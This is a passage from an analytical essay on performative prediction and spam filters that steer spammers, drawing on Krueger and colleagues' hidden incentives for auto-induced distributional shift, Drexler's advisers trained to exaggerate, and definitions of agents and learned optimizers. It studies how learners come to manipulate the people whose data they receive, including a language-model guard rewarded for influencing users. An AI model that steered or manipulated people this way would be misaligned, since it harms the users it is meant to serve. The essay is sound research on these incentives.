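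[Risk(θ_O, D(θ_S)) − Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S))] + [Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) − Risk(θ_O, D(θ_S))]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the filter while the mail stays the same, and the second is the effect of the change in the mail. In the example they are 11 − 10 = 1 and 6 − 11 = −5, so the provider saves 4. The first bracket cannot be negative, because a stable model is already the best one for its own data. So when an optimal model does better than a stable one, the entire gain comes from changing what other people do. A Stackelberg learner looks for the optimal model, and in this sense it steers them.

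How much the learner steers the attacker depends on the problem. In the earlier example with one data point, a weight of 2 was both stable and optimal when the true value was 2, so the learner had nothing to gain from steering. When the true value was 3, a weight of 2 was still the best commitment, although a weight of 3 would have fitted the resulting feature perfectly. The learner accepted an error to keep the attacker from shrinking the feature further.

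A retraining loop can also end up steering spammers, although at each step its learner only minimizes errors on a collection of messages. In the two-word example, the loop ends with a filter that blocks all four forms of the message, and spammers go back to sending their originals. On the mail that then arrives, the filter would make slightly fewer errors if it delivered the form with both words. It still blocks that form because the old attacks remain in the training data, and the block keeps spammers from returning to the disguise.

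Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a special case of a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning. The actions are the models that someone could deploy, the response map determines what happens next, and the risk takes the place of the reward. The filter is then an action, and the decision-maker is the learner or the person who chooses it. This decision-maker is simple because the environment reacts to each filter as if it were the first, so long-term planning has no benefit.

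Drexler makes a related distinction between two ways of training AI systems that give advice. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client who follows it and nothing to a client who doesn't. A frank description persuades half of the clients, and an exaggerated one persuades 90%. If the developer rewards the adviser for the average result across all clients, the frank description earns 5 and the exaggerated one earns 9, so the adviser learns to exaggerate. If the developer counts only the results for clients who follow the plan, both descriptions earn 10, and the adviser gains nothing by manipulating anyone. Drexler recommends the second method.

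A mail provider could similarly look for a stable filter instead of an optimal one, which is often easier. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that repeated retraining usually finds a stable model quickly if the data change smoothly with the model. Checking that a model is stable requires only the data it brings about, while proving that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would bring about.

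In the opening example, though, refusing to steer lowers the provider's payoff by 4 per campaign. An adviser's clients are better off if the adviser doesn't try to influence them, but a mail provider has good reason to discourage spam. I think the case against steering is much stronger when it affects people like the loan applicants who had to pay to raise their scores after the bank raised its cut-off.

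### Steering without an opponent model

A provider may end up with a steering filter without intending to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. If a developer judges a news recommender by its accuracy, the recommender can score better by predicting clicks well or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Ordinary training often doesn't teach it to drive readers away, because each update responds only to the current loss. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and tested whether changes to the training method would reveal it.

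In the first test, the learner makes two predictions in each round. The true values are random numbers centred on zero, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if one particular prediction exceeds 0.5, the other value is not random in the next round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on one value and removes the variance of the other. This lowers the total error if that variance is more than 0.25.

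A learner trained by gradient descent, which takes small steps to lower the current loss, passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often used the trick, even though the loss function had not changed.

Their second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should always defect and average −0.5 per round, even though constant cooperation would average 0. The basic learner did defect, but population-based training with many learners often produced cooperation. Another outer training method, which rewarded the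 total over several rounds, had the same effect.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the second test even without an outer layer of training. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated earlier. It then attributed that reward to its current action.

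The third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers visited less often when they had little interest in what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only above about 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify such influence, but not how often this happens in real recommenders.

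The paper also tests a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner between copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from its influence. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the baseline in both simple tests, except in some runs with small populations and very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well for the recommender.

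None of these learners had a model of how its outputs would change later data. They steered that data because the training method selected them based on results they had influenced. A mail provider would create similar conditions if it ran twenty versions of a filter on separate groups of customers and each month copied the versions that drew the fewest complaints. It might end up with filters that discourage spammers or drive away the customers who complain most.

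So a learner can steer people's behaviour without an opponent model, but having one lets it plan the steering. With an accurate response map, it can pick the strict filter before deploying anything, whereas selection on results requires trying many filters on real people. The map also makes the steering easier to see, because the designer has written down whose behaviour should change and why.

### What counts as an agent

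A loose definition of agency is choosing outputs for their effects on the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact one. Roughly, agents are systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and illustrates this with a mouse that can go left or right on a patch of ice. The mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will switch to going left.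 A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on what we include in the system. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Engineers who knew about the change would have designed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They conclude the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which the trained policy is frozen but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

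A deployed Stackelberg filter is like the thermostat. In the opening example, if rewording cost spammers 3 instead of 5, a provider that knew this would choose the lenient filter, so the provider's choice depends on how each filter affects spammers. The provider, or a program that solves the game for it, therefore meets the definition, while the installed filter does not. A learner that trains once on an archive of old mail doesn't meet it either, at least with respect to spammers, because it would produce the same filter however they were going to react.

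A drift tracker is a borderline case. The rough definition seems to cover it, because if spammers reacted differently, it would receive different mail and might train a different filter. But it only adapts to the mail it receives. In the opening example, it picks the lenient filter whatever rewording costs spammers, so nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is trying to influence them.

Kenton and colleagues compare their definition with several others, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. On that view, something is an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to reach an objective. Anyone who knows the weights of a fixed linear filter can predict a label by adding up the weighted features, so attributing an objective to the filter isn't useful. It is more useful for the learner, because a spammer trying to predict the next version of the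 filter would do well to assume that the learner is trying to make rewording unprofitable.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer by its internal workings rather than its behaviour. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, because its designer did the searching. They say neural networks that classify images are similar, since training optimizes the networks but the networks do not generally perform optimization themselves. The same is true of a Stackelberg filter, which only adds up features.

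The 2004 filter is a less clear case. For each message, it searches for the spammer's minimum-cost disguise under an explicit cost function, then chooses the label with the higher expected payoff. The definition, read literally, may cover this. But the larger search uses the spammer's objective, and the filter itself chooses only between two labels. It also takes the spammer's behaviour as given, so it can't choose a label to change that behaviour.

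The two definitions therefore apply to different systems. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers the learner behind the Stackelberg filter, which steers, although the filter it deploys does no search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition may cover the 2004 filter, which searches but doesn't steer. They say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for the kind of coherent objective that concerns them. The 2004 filter gives some reason to doubt that search is sufficient.

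### From predicting goals to having them

A system can predict a goal without adopting it. A translator has to represent what a swindler wants in order to translate his letter well, but it still only translates. Naveiro and colleagues' filter similarly simulates profit-seeking spammers only to decide which messages to block. I think this distinction between predicting and adopting a goal almost completely answers the worry about agency for a classifier that returns one label per message and scores labels in a fixed way.

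A filter that models its opponents at run time already has several parts of a planner: a set of possible outputs, a way of scoring them, and a model of how its opponents behave. It is less complete as an agent when the developer can easily change how outputs are scored.

Suppose a message has a 40% chance of being spam, and both kinds of error carry a loss of 1. Delivering the message has an expected loss of 0.4 and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.6, so the filter delivers it. Now suppose the developer tells the filter to count future losses too, and the opponent model predicts that each successful spam message will lead the spammer to send one more that gets through. The expected loss from delivering the message rises to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, above the 0.6 for blocking it. The filter therefore blocks a message that is probably legitimate, because delivering it could teach a spammer what gets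 through.

Changing a spam filter to minimize losses over a month instead of errors on each message is a step towards agency in the loose sense. The step is small if the filter already has an opponent model, because the new score depends on predictions of how spammers will react. This example is hypothetical, but it requires no technical advance. A developer only has to choose the new objective.

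A more speculative argument concerns neural networks that learn to model opponents without being designed to. People often get what they want by searching for good options, so a network that predicts people well might have to represent that kind of search. Training could then lead the network to use the same machinery to choose its own outputs, which would make it a planner itself.

Parts of this argument have some support. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a game-playing system that plans ahead by searching through future states. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues think that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar. They also cite experiments in which networks learned optimization algorithms. This makes learned search plausible, but the argument also requires that modelling people makes learned search more likely, and this evidence doesn't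 show that. The experiments of Krueger and colleagues don't show it either, because their learners were very simple (one had a single adjustable number) and steered as a result of selection. On this evidence, it is a conjecture that learners would reuse opponent models for planning.

Competition may also push developers to let systems act on their own predictions. Drexler expects this for fast, tactical decisions such as launching defensive missiles or trading on financial markets, where waiting for a person can mean losing. He expects little such pressure on strategic decisions, since a system that can make excellent choices can also offer people excellent options. A mail provider makes both kinds of decision. Nobody can review every message, so the filter has to label them by itself. But the provider chooses which filter to deploy only occasionally, so it could keep control by having a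 person make that choice after seeing how each candidate would affect spammers and customers.

This division is harder to maintain for a language-model guard that does more than allow or block requests. It might ask what a request is for, give a warning, or offer a partial answer, and each of these can change what the user does next. If a developer trains the guard on whether users eventually cause harm, it is rewarded for influencing users, just as Drexler's adviser is rewarded for persuading clients. Rewarding it instead for judging each user's purpose correctly removes most of that incentive. Some may remain if the guard asks questions, because it can make its task easier by drawing out answers that are simple to classify.

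Freezing the guard's weights may not settle whether it is an agent either. Kenton and colleagues classify most frozen policies as non-agents because they can't respond to a change in what their actions do. They also note that it is easy to inform people of such a change by telling them. The same is true of a language model. A tester could tell the guard that blocked users now take their requests to a chatbot with no safeguards, then check whether it blocks fewer borderline requests and offers more safe, partial answers. A single shift in behaviour could be a response to the instruction's wording, so the tester would also have to describe other consequences, including some that make blocking more effective. If the guard's decisions followed the stated consequences in each case, it would pass a rough version of the test for agency with its weights unchanged.
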